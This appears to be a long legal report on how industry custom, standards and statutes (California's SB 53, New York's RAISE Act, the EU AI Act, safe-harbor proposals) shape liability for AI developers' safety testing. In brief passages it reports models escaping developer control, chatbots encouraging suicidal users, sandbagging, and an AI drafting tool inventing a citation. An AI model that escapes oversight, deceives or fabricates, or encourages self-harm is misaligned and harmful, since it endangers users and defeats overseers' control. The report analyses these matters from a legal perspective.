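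He doubts such penalties would be enough. In a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, he argued for building on tort law and warned that detailed regulation might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now thinks they are emerging and wants the law to require developers to investigate risks and let independent bodies check their work before anyone is hurt.

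## How courts use standards in technology and AI lawsuits

Until legislatures impose such duties, American courts will assess a developer's defense of its testing under rules that judges developed in cases about ladders, forklifts and scaffolds. Manufacturers of such equipment have argued for decades that they met the industry standard. Hurwitz and Lu collected these cases and found that courts often consider the argument but that it rarely decides the case.

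### A survey of 107 cases

Hurwitz and Lu searched the legal database Westlaw for opinions in which phrases such as "industry standard" appeared near words about liability, or in which terms from design-defect law appeared with the names of standards bodies. They read the results and kept 107 cases with a substantive discussion of how a standard bore on the decision. They conclude that complying with a standard almost never decides a case by itself, and that violating one is rarely enough by itself for the plaintiff to win.

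They acknowledge that the sample is not comprehensive and is too small for econometric work. They also don't report how many of the 107 cases had each outcome, so "almost never" is their impression from reading the cases. Some lawsuits never produce an opinion. If lawyers turn away injured people because the manufacturer met every standard, compliance protects companies more than the opinions suggest.

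Hurwitz and Lu wrote the survey with help from ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. They gave it their case summaries and outlines, asked it to find further patterns and produce a first draft, and then revised the text. They disclose some of their prompts, including one in which they told the program it had made at least one false citation and asked it to find an example. Some errors remain in the survey. One footnote merges a Pennsylvania case and a New York case into one that does not exist, and another dates *Young v. Pollock* to 2008, though the Eighth Circuit decided it in 2005.

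These slips do not undermine the main conclusion, which agrees with the Restatement's rule on custom, but they are a good reason to read an opinion before relying on the survey's description of it. The survey describes *Sappington v. Skyjack*, a case about a construction lift, accurately, but it makes the ruling in *Sullivan v. Werner*, a case about a scaffold, sound firmer than it was.

### What a standard can prove

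Lawyers use standards to prove several things, and a court may allow one use while forbidding another. The table gives examples reported by Hurwitz and Lu, along with invented AI versions.

| What the standard is meant to prove | Example | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Breach or defect | In *Bhoodai*, jurors could weigh ISO standards, but a violation was not automatically a breach | A developer skipped a test that a published specification recommends |
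| Feasibility | In *Sappington*, a 1999 standard helped show what a manufacturer could have built in 1995 | A test that becomes standard in 2028 was already possible in 2026 |
| Knowledge | In *Fillingane*, a 1975 standard could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974 | A 2027 guideline on sandbagging does not prove what developers knew in 2026 |
| Misrepresentation | In *Herrera*, an expert could testify that a company advertised compliance without testing for it | A developer claims to follow a risk framework but has no records of doing so |

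*Sappington* shows how much can depend on the purpose. Doyle Sappington, a carpenter, was working on a parking garage in Kansas City when he backed a scissor lift into a hole made in the concrete floor earlier that day. The lift tipped over with its platform raised about 26 feet, and he died of his injuries. Skyjack had built the lift in 1995, and it met the standard in force at the time.

His family argued that Skyjack should already have been selling its next model, which had bars that dropped down to keep the lift upright if a wheel went into a hole. Skyjack first made that model in 1997. The family's expert relied partly on a 1999 American National Standards Institute (ANSI) standard that requires stability tests. He said those tests had led every manufacturer to add such bars.

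The trial judge excluded the family's experts and dismissed the case, partly because a standard from 1999 could not have guided a design from 1995. Bye (2008), in *Sappington v. Skyjack, Inc*, agreed with that point about the standard but reversed the decision. The family was using the standard to help show that the safer lift was feasible in 1995, and did not claim that it described the state of the art that year. Their other evidence of feasibility included a competitor's use of similar protection on its lifts as early as 1987, and Skyjack had discussed the need for such protection in its own memos since January 1995.

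The standard also supplied test conditions that were missing from the evidence. According to the family, Skyjack had driven the new model into a drop-off 30 to 50 times and it had stayed upright every time, but Skyjack's witness did not describe the conditions. Because Skyjack conceded that the model had passed the required tests, Bye could take the conditions from the standard, which required the lift to stay upright at full height and top speed while carrying 850 pounds, nearly three times the load in the accident.

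Most AI tests have no agreed specification that a court could consult. If a developer's witness testifies only that the model passed red-teaming, the judge cannot look up what that involved.

Complying with a standard seems to help defendants most against punitive damages. Hurwitz and Lu cite several cases in which courts kept punitive damages from the jury or treated compliance as evidence against awarding them, including one about a forklift that met both ANSI standards and federal workplace rules. A company that follows the accepted standard is less likely to have consciously disregarded a danger. A developer that ran the customary tests might therefore have to compensate the victim but avoid punitive damages, unless the tests revealed the danger and the developer released the model anyway.

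### Who wrote the standard, and for whom

In *Bhoodai*, the way ISO develops its standards counted in their favor. In *Fayerweather*, by contrast, a Wisconsin court noted that the ANSI standards were voluntary and pointed to evidence about the committee's members, which raised doubts about whether the committee represented the industry broadly. A party that relies on an AI standard should expect questions about which companies drafted it and who else took part.

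A company's own policy is also relevant, but it does not necessarily create a legal duty. In a case about genetically modified corn, farmers and others argued that the seed company Syngenta had taken on a duty by promising to follow an industry policy. The court rejected this argument, but the case concerned only financial losses. Hurwitz and Lu explain that such a claim typically requires proof that someone relied on the promise or that it increased the risk. Few victims of an AI accident will have read the developer's safety framework, so most will do better to offer a broken promise as evidence of carelessness than to argue that the promise created a duty.

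A court may keep a standard from jurors because of whom it was written for. Federal workplace safety rules from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) mainly bind employers, so some courts have refused to let plaintiffs use them against machine manufacturers. In *Whyte*, an Ohio court kept a manufacturer from using a standard on the safe use of hammers to show that a customer had misused one, because jurors might have thought the standard legally bound the customer.

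Other courts are more flexible. In *Gillespie v. Edmier*, a case about the steps on a dump trailer, the plaintiffs' expert relied on OSHA and ANSI criteria. Hurwitz and Lu report that the Illinois court considered those criteria relevant to the design. The opinion also records testimony that a grab handle at the top of the trailer would have cost around $100.

AI systems will lead to many disputes about whom a standard is meant for, because several companies may share responsibility for one product. Suppose a developer trains a model, a second company builds a medical chatbot on it, and a hospital offers the chatbot to patients. Guidance that hospitals should have a nurse review the chatbot's advice is little help in deciding which tests the developer should have run. The developer might still cite this guidance to argue that it expected a nurse to catch mistakes.

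Many AI standards also cover how a company is managed, not its product. Under ISO/IEC 42001, for example, a company can be certified as having a system for identifying risks, assigning responsibility and recording decisions. That is some evidence of an orderly company, but a jury would still need to know whether anyone tested for the danger that injured the plaintiff.

Judges decide many of these questions before trial, when one side asks them to exclude the other's expert. In *Milanowicz*, a case about a lift truck, a federal court excluded an expert who had listed the applicable standards in his report but never applied them. Hurwitz and Lu were most surprised by how often courts treated standards this way, as a problem of evidence, without asking whether the standard defined reasonable care. An expert who testifies that a developer "fell short of NIST's framework" should therefore be ready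 to identify which part the developer ignored, explain why that part applies to the developer, and connect the omission to the accident.

### When the standard is a law

Violating a safety statute can by itself establish a breach of duty, as with the unfenced hotel pool. This doctrine, negligence per se, applies only if the plaintiff belongs to the group the statute was meant to protect and suffered the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. The plaintiff must still prove that the violation caused the injury. Some states treat the violation only as evidence of negligence.

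In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court applied the doctrine to a man who drove a buggy after dark without the lights a statute required. The jury could not excuse him on the ground that a careful person might have done the same.

In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), the same court declined to extend this reasoning to a licensing law. A patient injured by a man practicing medicine without a license still had to prove that the treatment was careless, because an unlicensed person can treat someone properly. The court also accepted some excuses for violating a statute. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), it did not hold the violation against two people who walked on the prohibited side of a highway because traffic on the other side was much heavier.

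For AI, much will depend on what a statute requires. If a law required developers to test whether their models help people make biological weapons, skipping the test would resemble driving without lights. Victims of a biological attack could rely on that violation in court, but victims of a bank fraud could not, because the law was not meant to prevent fraud. If a law only required the developer to file a report, failing to file would be more like the missing license, because it would prove that the company broke the law but not that its tests were careless.

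Executive Order 14409 is even less useful to plaintiffs, since a developer cannot violate a voluntary scheme by staying out of it.

Obeying a statute helps a defendant less than breaking it hurts. Legislators write rules in advance for ordinary conditions, and often settle for what they can pass, without deciding that nobody will ever need to do more. A driver going 54 miles per hour in thick fog may be careless even though the speed limit is 55. A developer that runs only the test a statute requires, after its own staff have warned of a different danger, is in much the same position.

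Legislatures can make compliance a defense. Hurwitz and Lu cite a Michigan law that, with some exceptions, protected the makers of federally approved drugs from liability. Without such a provision, compliance is usually just one piece of evidence for the jury to consider.

### When the product itself is on trial

An injured person can often sue under product liability law as well as for negligence. She may claim that the product departed from its intended design (a manufacturing defect), that the design itself was defective, or that the warnings were inadequate. Under section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which many states have followed, the seller of a defective product can be liable even if it "has exercised all possible care".

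Courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if the probability and seriousness of the harm outweighed the cost of preventing it. The second test closely resembles Hand's formula, but courts use it to judge the product rather than the people who made it, as they would in a negligence case.

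Suppose a developer runs every customary test on a chatbot, and none reveals that the chatbot begins to encourage suicidal users after several hours of conversation. In a negligence case, the jury asks whether a prudent developer would have tested longer conversations. In a product liability case, the jury can find the chatbot defective even if no other developer tested conversations that long.

States disagree about whether a jury in a product case should hear about industry practice. Michael Sullivan was badly hurt when the platform of a mobile scaffold collapsed under him. He claimed the design was defective because a user could accidentally rotate the pins holding the platform in place. The manufacturer, Werner, had an expert ready to testify that most manufacturers used such pins and that the scaffold met OSHA and ANSI standards.

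The trial judge excluded all evidence of standards. During deliberations the jurors asked whether OSHA inspected every product on the market, and the judge told them not to consider OSHA. When the jurors asked to examine a scaffold, the lawyers covered its certification stickers. The jury awarded Sullivan $2.5 million.

In *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, Mundy (2023) approved the exclusion of compliance evidence. She reasoned that compliance shows how the manufacturer behaved and what a standards body thinks of the product, but proves nothing about the product's characteristics. A manufacturer may presumably still present evidence of the features that made the product compliant. In an AI case, a developer could then tell the jury how often its chatbot refused to discuss methods of suicide, but not that this rate met an industry benchmark.

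The line is hard to defend under a risk-utility test. Jurors are supposed to consider whether a safer design was practical and what it would have cost, and most manufacturers' choice of the same pins has some bearing on both. The better argument for exclusion is that jurors may assume an official-looking sticker settles whether the design was defective. A judge could address that danger by instructing them that it doesn't, as judges do in most of the country.

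Hurwitz and Lu present the exclusion as the holding of Pennsylvania's Supreme Court, but only three of the six justices joined Mundy's opinion. A fourth agreed with the result but thought the record inadequate to decide the legal question, according to Faegre Drinker's *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States in Prohibiting Evidence*. The lower appeals court's unanimous ruling upholding the exclusion therefore stands, but the state's highest court has not firmly settled the point. Werner told the court that at least 45 states and the District of Columbia admit such evidence.

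California takes a middle position. According to Hurwitz and Lu, its Supreme Court held in *Kim v. Toyota* that evidence of industry custom is allowed for limited purposes, such as showing whether a safer design was feasible and what it would cost. A manufacturer may not use such evidence to argue that it should win because it was careful. Several of the largest AI developers are headquartered in California, so this rule may matter more than Pennsylvania's.

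These rules apply only if a court decides that the AI system is a product. Developers can argue that a chatbot is a service because they run it on their own computers, rent it by subscription and update it every few weeks. Plaintiffs reply that people buy and use it like any other consumer product.

### What the AI cases have decided so far

**Character.AI.** *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an early test of that question. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking with invented companions, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Her claims concerned the relationship the app had built with a child, how foreseeable the harm was, and the safeguards the company had left out, more than any failure to test the app.

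In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the main claims. She was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. In January 2026 news organizations reported that the parties had settled this and related cases on undisclosed terms. So no jury decided how much care the company should have taken. Hurwitz and Lu point out that early settlements may slow the development of precedent but still push companies to change their practices.

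**ChatGPT.** Testing is more prominent in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o to about a week so that it could release the model before a Google launch. The plaintiffs in seven more lawsuits filed in November 2025 made similar allegations.

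Plaintiffs with evidence for such a claim could compare the testing OpenAI did with the testing it had planned, so they would not need to prove an industry custom. OpenAI's schedule would not define reasonable care, since a company may plan more tests than a prudent developer needs, but the company would have to explain what it left out and why. Proof that rivals also tested for only a week would be a weak defense if OpenAI's own staff had thought a week was too short.

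Lawsuits over Tesla's driver-assistance systems accuse the company of overstating what the systems can do and failing to guard against foreseeable misuse. One of them, *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal case in Florida over a fatal crash, is the clearest example so far of a defendant relying on a consensus standard. Tesla wanted to cite SAE J3016, a standard from a society of automotive engineers that sorts driving automation into levels. At level 2, the driver must supervise the car at all times. The judge refused the plaintiffs' request to exclude the document as unfairly prejudicial.

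Tesla still lost, and on August 1, 2025, the jury ordered it to pay more than $240 million. Nobody can tell how much weight the jurors gave to J3016, but the document only classifies systems by how much of the driving they do. It does not establish that a level 2 system is safe, that the manufacturer has tested it adequately, or that the name "Autopilot" won't lead drivers to expect more than level 2. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer made the point about the name to the Associated Press.

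Customers have used the same levels against Tesla in a separate class action over its advertising, which is partly about whether "Full Self-Driving" implied a higher level of automation than the cars had. A developer that describes its model in standard terms may likewise be held to them.

In November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies on a California statute that forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. The nonprofits want a court order, not damages. They begin with the escape of OpenAI's models in July and allege that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems.

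Common practice offers little defense against this theory. The nonprofits begin by accusing all five developers of building something that none can control, rather than accusing one of testing less than its rivals, so evidence that the five test in similar ways would hardly answer the accusation. The nonprofits also cite the companies' own statements. Platkin LLP quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, and cites a warning in Anthropic's stock registration papers that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

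In an ordinary negligence case, such statements would be good evidence that a company knew the possible loss was enormous. They would be much weaker evidence that it should have run a particular test, because a guess about the future of AI does not show how much that test would reduce the risk.

A private plaintiff can sue under the California statute only if it has lost money or property. Before any judge considers the companies' testing, the companies will probably dispute whether the nonprofits meet that requirement. They can also argue that elected legislators, rather than courts, should decide whether to halt an industry.

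### The American Law Institute's project

Judges have few rulings to guide them, so they may look to the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project to draw rules for AI accidents from existing tort law. The institute's council approved the project in October 2024. The two scholars in charge are Mark Geistfeld of New York University and Ramakrishnan, who proposed the penalties for developers that fail to look for dangers.

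Geistfeld explains in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that the American Law Institute is not writing a Restatement because there are not yet enough court decisions to restate. This gives the drafters more freedom to recommend rules, but it gives judges less reason to treat those rules as settled law. The institute's project covers bodily injury and property damage, and leaves defamation, privacy and copyright to others. It would seem to cover a suicide or a crash, but might not cover a hacked company that lost only confidential data.

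The project's page lists employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It also lists judges, Choi, and Stewart and Peck, the two plaintiffs' lawyers who want Hand's rule to apply to doctors. The developers thus have a chance to defend their practices to the drafters in front of people who will argue with them.

The American Law Institute scheduled a June 26, 2026, meeting on a draft, and its *ALI Reporter Summer 2026* (2026) still listed the project as current in July. Only members and project participants can read the drafts, so the public cannot yet see how much weight the drafts would give to a developer's claim that it tested the way its competitors did.

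## How statutes and safe harbors give industry practice legal force

Legislatures can decide how much weight industry practice carries instead of leaving that to judges. They can require a common practice, protect companies that follow it, or demand something better. So far, American laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to describe their safety practices and then follow them.

### Four ways to write practice into law

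Legislators can require companies to disclose what they do. They can require reasonable care and let courts or regulators decide what that means. They can write a particular standard into law. Or they can reward companies that meet a standard with a presumption that they obeyed the law or with a safe harbor, which protects them from some or all liability.

The choice matters most when practice changes. Suppose all five invented companies run the unlocked test, then all stop because it delays their releases.

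| Technique | A law about the unlocked test | What happens when all five stop |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers must publish whether they run it | They have to admit it, but they may stop |
| Reasonable care | Developers must take reasonable care to find biological dangers | A court can still find them careless, though the new custom helps them |
| Fixed standard | Developers must run it before every release | All five break the law |
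| Presumption or safe harbor | Developers that run it get legal protection | They lose the protection but break no rule |

### Railroad couplers

In the 1880s, most American freight cars had link-and-pin couplers. A brakeman stood between two cars as they came together, guided an iron link into a socket and dropped a pin through it. Many brakemen lost fingers or hands, and some died between the cars.

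Eli Janney patented a coupler in 1873 that locked when two railroad cars bumped together. A railroad gained little if it was the only one to install the coupler, because its crews constantly had to join its cars to those of other lines. The Master Car Builders' Association adopted Janney's type as its standard in the late 1880s, but it couldn't make railroads buy it.

In 1893 Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act, which required couplers that locked automatically on impact and that workers could release without going between the cars. The Act did not name Janney's device. Congress gave the railroads' trade association 90 days to choose a standard height for the drawbars that hold the couplers, and told a federal commission to choose one if the association failed to. The association chose 34½ inches above the rails for standard-gauge track, with an allowance of three inches.

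In *Johnson v. Southern Pacific* (1904), a brakeman lost a hand trying to couple a locomotive to a dining car. Both had automatic couplers, but the couplers were incompatible. The railroad argued that it had obeyed the Safety Appliance Act because each vehicle carried the required equipment. The Supreme Court disagreed because the Act was meant to keep workers from having to go between the cars. An AI developer could make the railroad's argument if a law merely required "a biological evaluation" and the developer ran one that did not suit its model.

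The Court went further in *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Taylor* (1908), which concerned a brakeman who died coupling cars with drawbars of unequal height. It held that once Congress had made the industry's standard drawbar height law, a railroad that failed to meet it could not use reasonable care as a defense. The railroads also could not lower the standard by all neglecting their drawbars.

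That worked because an inspector could check a drawbar with a ruler, and because the industry had years of injuries to learn from. Nobody can yet measure an AI model's safety that simply.

### California's duty to describe

In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, the first American statute on frontier AI safety. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the legislature's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but not all of them reported enough. Lawmakers therefore made the voluntary practice compulsory. In *Governing Frontier AI*, Tran (2025) gives Anthropic as an example of a developer that already published much of what the law requires, and xAI as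 one that critics had accused of secrecy.

Each large developer must publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects, including the incorporation of national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The word "approaches" makes this a weak duty. A developer could apparently comply by explaining that it had considered a common test and decided against it. California's attorney general might reply that a developer that incorporates none of these standards or practices has no approach to incorporating them, but that argument would not establish which tests the developer had to run. A California State Assembly committee likewise wrote in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures.

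SB 53 does not define "industry consensus." If four of five developers run a test, it is customary, but the fifth could argue that there is no consensus as long as it disagrees. If that argument were accepted, every large developer would have something close to a veto over what counts as consensus.

The stricter duty requires a developer to comply with its own framework. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty for noncompliance, of up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company covered, each penalty would be at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

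Each company therefore writes much of its own duty. A developer breaks the law if its framework promises the unlocked test and it quietly skips the test. If it removes the promise first, it only has to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The law also gives developers some reason to promise less, since a company that promises fifty precautions and misses one is exposed to a penalty, while a company that promises ten and keeps them all is not.

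The legislature anticipated that parts of the law would go out of date. From January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend annual changes to the definitions of the models and companies covered, considering widely accepted standards. The department can only advise, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains, so changing the definitions requires new legislation. Its annual recommendations do not cover which tests developers should run.

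SB 53 may help plaintiffs in negligence lawsuits more than it helps the attorney general. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A plaintiff who wants to prove an industry custom can compare these reports instead of relying on what a company's head of safety says, though developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security. According to AGORA's text, the law's duties add to those under other laws, so a developer that complies with SB 53 can still be negligent.

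### New York drops reasonable care

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised the original version of New York's RAISE Act for requiring reasonable safety protocols and barring companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Under that version, a court could have found every developer's testing inadequate, just as Hand was willing to find a whole industry's practice inadequate in the tugboat case.

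Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed with legislators to change it, and she signed the changes on March 27, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes them as bringing the act into line with California's law.

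The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals and replaces the original article, dropping its ban on unreasonable risk. A large developer must now describe "in detail" how it "handles" much the same subjects as in California, including "industry consensus best practices". This wording makes a vague answer harder to defend, but it still doesn't oblige a developer to adopt any practice.

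Hochul's objection had some merit, since a company can't know in advance what a court will consider reasonable. But the same vagueness would have let the duty become stricter as researchers learned more, without a new statute. New York instead chose duties that a company can check off.

The state did add some provisions that California lacks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by developer fees, can make rules to implement the Act. It may also consider additional reporting and publication requirements. That language would support requiring more detail about a developer's tests, but it is a much weaker basis for requiring a particular test. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for violations after the first.

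The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives injured people no right to sue over violations, but it does not change their existing rights. A victim could still sue for ordinary negligence and offer the developer's broken promise as evidence.

### The state of the art in Europe

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning harm that could spread widely through society, to evaluate those models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Developers must also conduct and document adversarial testing, which includes red-teaming.

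The state of the art can improve while custom stays the same, and the state of the art does not get worse when developers become careless. If all five companies cut their testing in half, the methods they abandoned would still exist, and Article 55 would still require the companies' tests to reflect those methods.

The duty depends more on developers than this suggests. They invent many of the best tests, and the authorities can't hold a company to a method that its rival keeps secret. "Standardised" also conflicts with "state of the art", because a committee may need years to agree on a protocol that researchers replace in months.

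The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to help developers meet these duties. The code treats the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond accepted best practice, so a developer can't meet that standard just by showing that its rivals test the same way. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

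A developer that follows the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission does not have to accept that the developer has complied. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, notes that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A developer that uses neither the code nor an official standard has to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

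Only the Commission enforces these duties, and its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, so breaking the European rule could cost hundreds of times more than a violation in California.

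The Omnibus uses the state of the art differently in its ban on AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban, which applies from December 2, 2026, can cover a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under the regulation's recitals, safeguards are adequate if they both match state-of-the-art measures and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Even the best available filter would not meet this test if users routinely got around it.

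| Law | What it requires | Effect of a change in industry practice | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Describe the approach to "industry-consensus best practices" and follow one's own framework | The disclosure duty stays fixed; each developer can raise or lower its own promises | California's attorney general |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Describe this in detail and follow one's own framework | The same, unless the new office requires more disclosure | New York's attorney general, with some powers for the new office |
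| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluate models with tools "reflecting the state of the art" | Rises with better methods; should not fall when developers test less | The European Commission |

### A presumption without finished standards

The EU's strongest reward for following a written standard is the presumption of conformity. The Commission asks European standards bodies to write a "harmonised" standard for a legal requirement. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the *Official Journal*, Article 40 of the EU AI Act directs authorities to presume that a system or model that meets the standard also meets the requirement.

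The presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers. If a harmonised standard covered tests for biological dangers but not for deception, a developer that followed it would still have to show that its deception tests were good enough. Unlike the state of the art, the standard also stays the same until a committee revises it, so a developer could keep the presumption for a while by running a test that researchers already knew how to improve.

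Companies may ignore a harmonised standard and prove compliance another way. Most will probably follow it, because otherwise they would have to argue their case to a regulator. A standard that is voluntary in theory can therefore become customary practice within a year or two of publication, even if hardly any company worked that way before.

For "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the standards were not ready in time. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported that several would arrive only by April 2027, while the main duties were due to apply on August 2, 2026. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) adds that member states were also late in naming supervisory authorities.

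The Omnibus postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. It postponed those for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to August 2, 2028. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

The Commission first proposed that the duties for high-risk AI systems start when the standards were ready. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Under the Commission's plan, companies could have delayed the law by slowing work in the standards committees, where they have seats. Fixed dates remove that reason to stall, but if the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them.

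As fallbacks, the European Commission has been drafting interim guidelines and, under *Article 41*, can issue its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard.

Part of the delay came from the committee's size and the need for its members to agree. A deeper difficulty, according to a newsletter by adamleonsmith, was that the EU was asking for standards in areas "where there is no existing state of the art". The Master Car Builders could choose among couplers that already worked, but a committee with no established method has to invent one or settle for describing procedures. Either way, the presumption would rest on very little experience.

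Meeting a harmonised standard also does not settle whether a victim gets compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after December 9, 2026, covers software, including AI. Under it, a court presumes that a product was defective if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. A manufacturer can escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was not enough to discover the defect, though member states may limit or remove that defense.

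Following common practice is not enough to establish that defense. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the EU's highest court held that similar words in the previous directive referred to the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not to the practices and safety standards of the manufacturer's industry. A single well-known paper describing a danger could therefore defeat the defense, even if every developer had ignored it.

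### Trading certification for protection

American law could offer developers protection from lawsuits in return for better testing. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that a government commission license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers against them once a year. Developers could choose whether to join, and nobody could sue a certified developer in tort for harm caused by other people's misuse of its models.

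A developer would lose the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdrew its certificate. The commission could also revoke the private body's license, and all of that body's clients would then lose their protection at once. Ball intends this to stop developers from flocking to the most lenient certifier, since each would risk losing its protection because of the others' conduct.

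The threat to revoke a certifying body's license may be too severe to be credible. If one lax body had certified four of the five largest developers, revoking its license would immediately expose most of the industry to lawsuits, so a commission might well look for reasons not to do it.

Ball's safe harbor would keep ordinary liability for a developer's own accidents. If a model escaped during internal use and harmed an outside organization such as Hugging Face, that organization could still sue. But if a criminal used a carelessly tested model to build a computer worm, as in the earlier scenario, the victims would have no claim against a certified developer unless they could prove something worse than ordinary carelessness.

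Ball defends this by comparing AI with the telephone network and the power grid. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company over a swindler's call, and nobody thinks an electricity supplier should pay for every crime committed with its power. Intelligence has even more uses than electricity, so he doubts courts could say which misuses a developer should have foreseen.

The analogy is only partly convincing. A model might help write a swindler's lies, which a phone company does not do. Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests and can often monitor how customers use them, so they have far more control over misuse than a power company does. Ball acknowledges that many of the industries with such protection are among the most heavily regulated in America.

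Ball also objects that lawsuits would leave judges and juries with no expertise in AI to write the first standards, in whatever order accidents occurred. By his account, only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal program for vaccine injuries. But that program compensates people who can no longer easily sue the manufacturer, while his safe harbor would take away some victims' claims without creating a fund to compensate them.

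His bargain also depends on the lawsuits he criticizes, because the safe harbor is attractive only if developers already have good reason to fear being sued. Suppose a developer expects to pay $4 million a year in damages for misuse, and certification would cost it $3 million a year in audits and extra tests. Joining saves it $1 million a year. If only one victim in ten traces the harm to the developer's model, its expected damages fall to $400,000, and it stays out.

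In Ball's weaker versions, the protection could stop at a set amount of damage, such as $500 million, or certification could create a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care. Such a presumption might change little in a negligence case, because the plaintiff already has to prove carelessness. It would matter more if the statute required unusually strong evidence to overcome it, or if jurors treated the certificate as conclusive proof of reasonable care.

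Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the paper, promotes a similar plan for what it calls "independent verification organizations". Elected officials would decide which outcomes developers must achieve, such as keeping a certain risk low, and licensed private organizations would work out how to test for them. This gives the government a larger role than Ball's plan, in which the private bodies set the safety standards and legislators might add targets later. Fathom's plan would improve on Ball's if officials could define the outcomes precisely, but for rare catastrophes they would have as little evidence as anyone else.

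California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025. An early version of the bill had the attorney general designate private certifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. A developer whose model was certified at the time of an injury would have had a defense to claims for personal injury and property damage. The legislature did not enact the bill that year.

### Freezing an immature practice

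The main objection to a safe harbor is that it could fix today's testing in place before anyone knows whether it works. Suppose the certified test leaves a 2 percent chance of a $100 million accident. A better test then appears that costs $300,000 more and leaves a 1 percent chance, so it would prevent $1 million of expected harm. If injured people would win half of their lawsuits, the better test saves the developer

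0.01 × 50% × $100 million = $500,000

in expected damages, and the developer adopts it. With a complete safe harbor it saves nothing, so the developer has no legal reason to spend the $300,000.

In principle, ordinary negligence law handles improvements in testing better, because a jury can ask why a developer ignored them. A safe harbor prevents the jury from asking for as long as the certificate lasts. It might also delay better tests, because certified developers would have less reason to pay for the research.

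Ball replies that private bodies can revise their standards much faster than a government agency can, and that competition among them would encourage experiments. A safe harbor can also help with the problem Parchomovsky and Stein identified, that a company using an unfamiliar method has to defend it to a jury. If a certifier approves the method, the company no longer faces that risk.

Some legislatures have tied safe harbors to frameworks that change over time. A 2018 Ohio law gives a business a defense to some data breach lawsuits if its security program reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's. When NIST revises its framework, businesses have a year to conform to the new version or they lose the defense. A Texas AI law, in force since January 2026, similarly gives a defense to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if it substantially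 complies with the latest version of NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognized framework.

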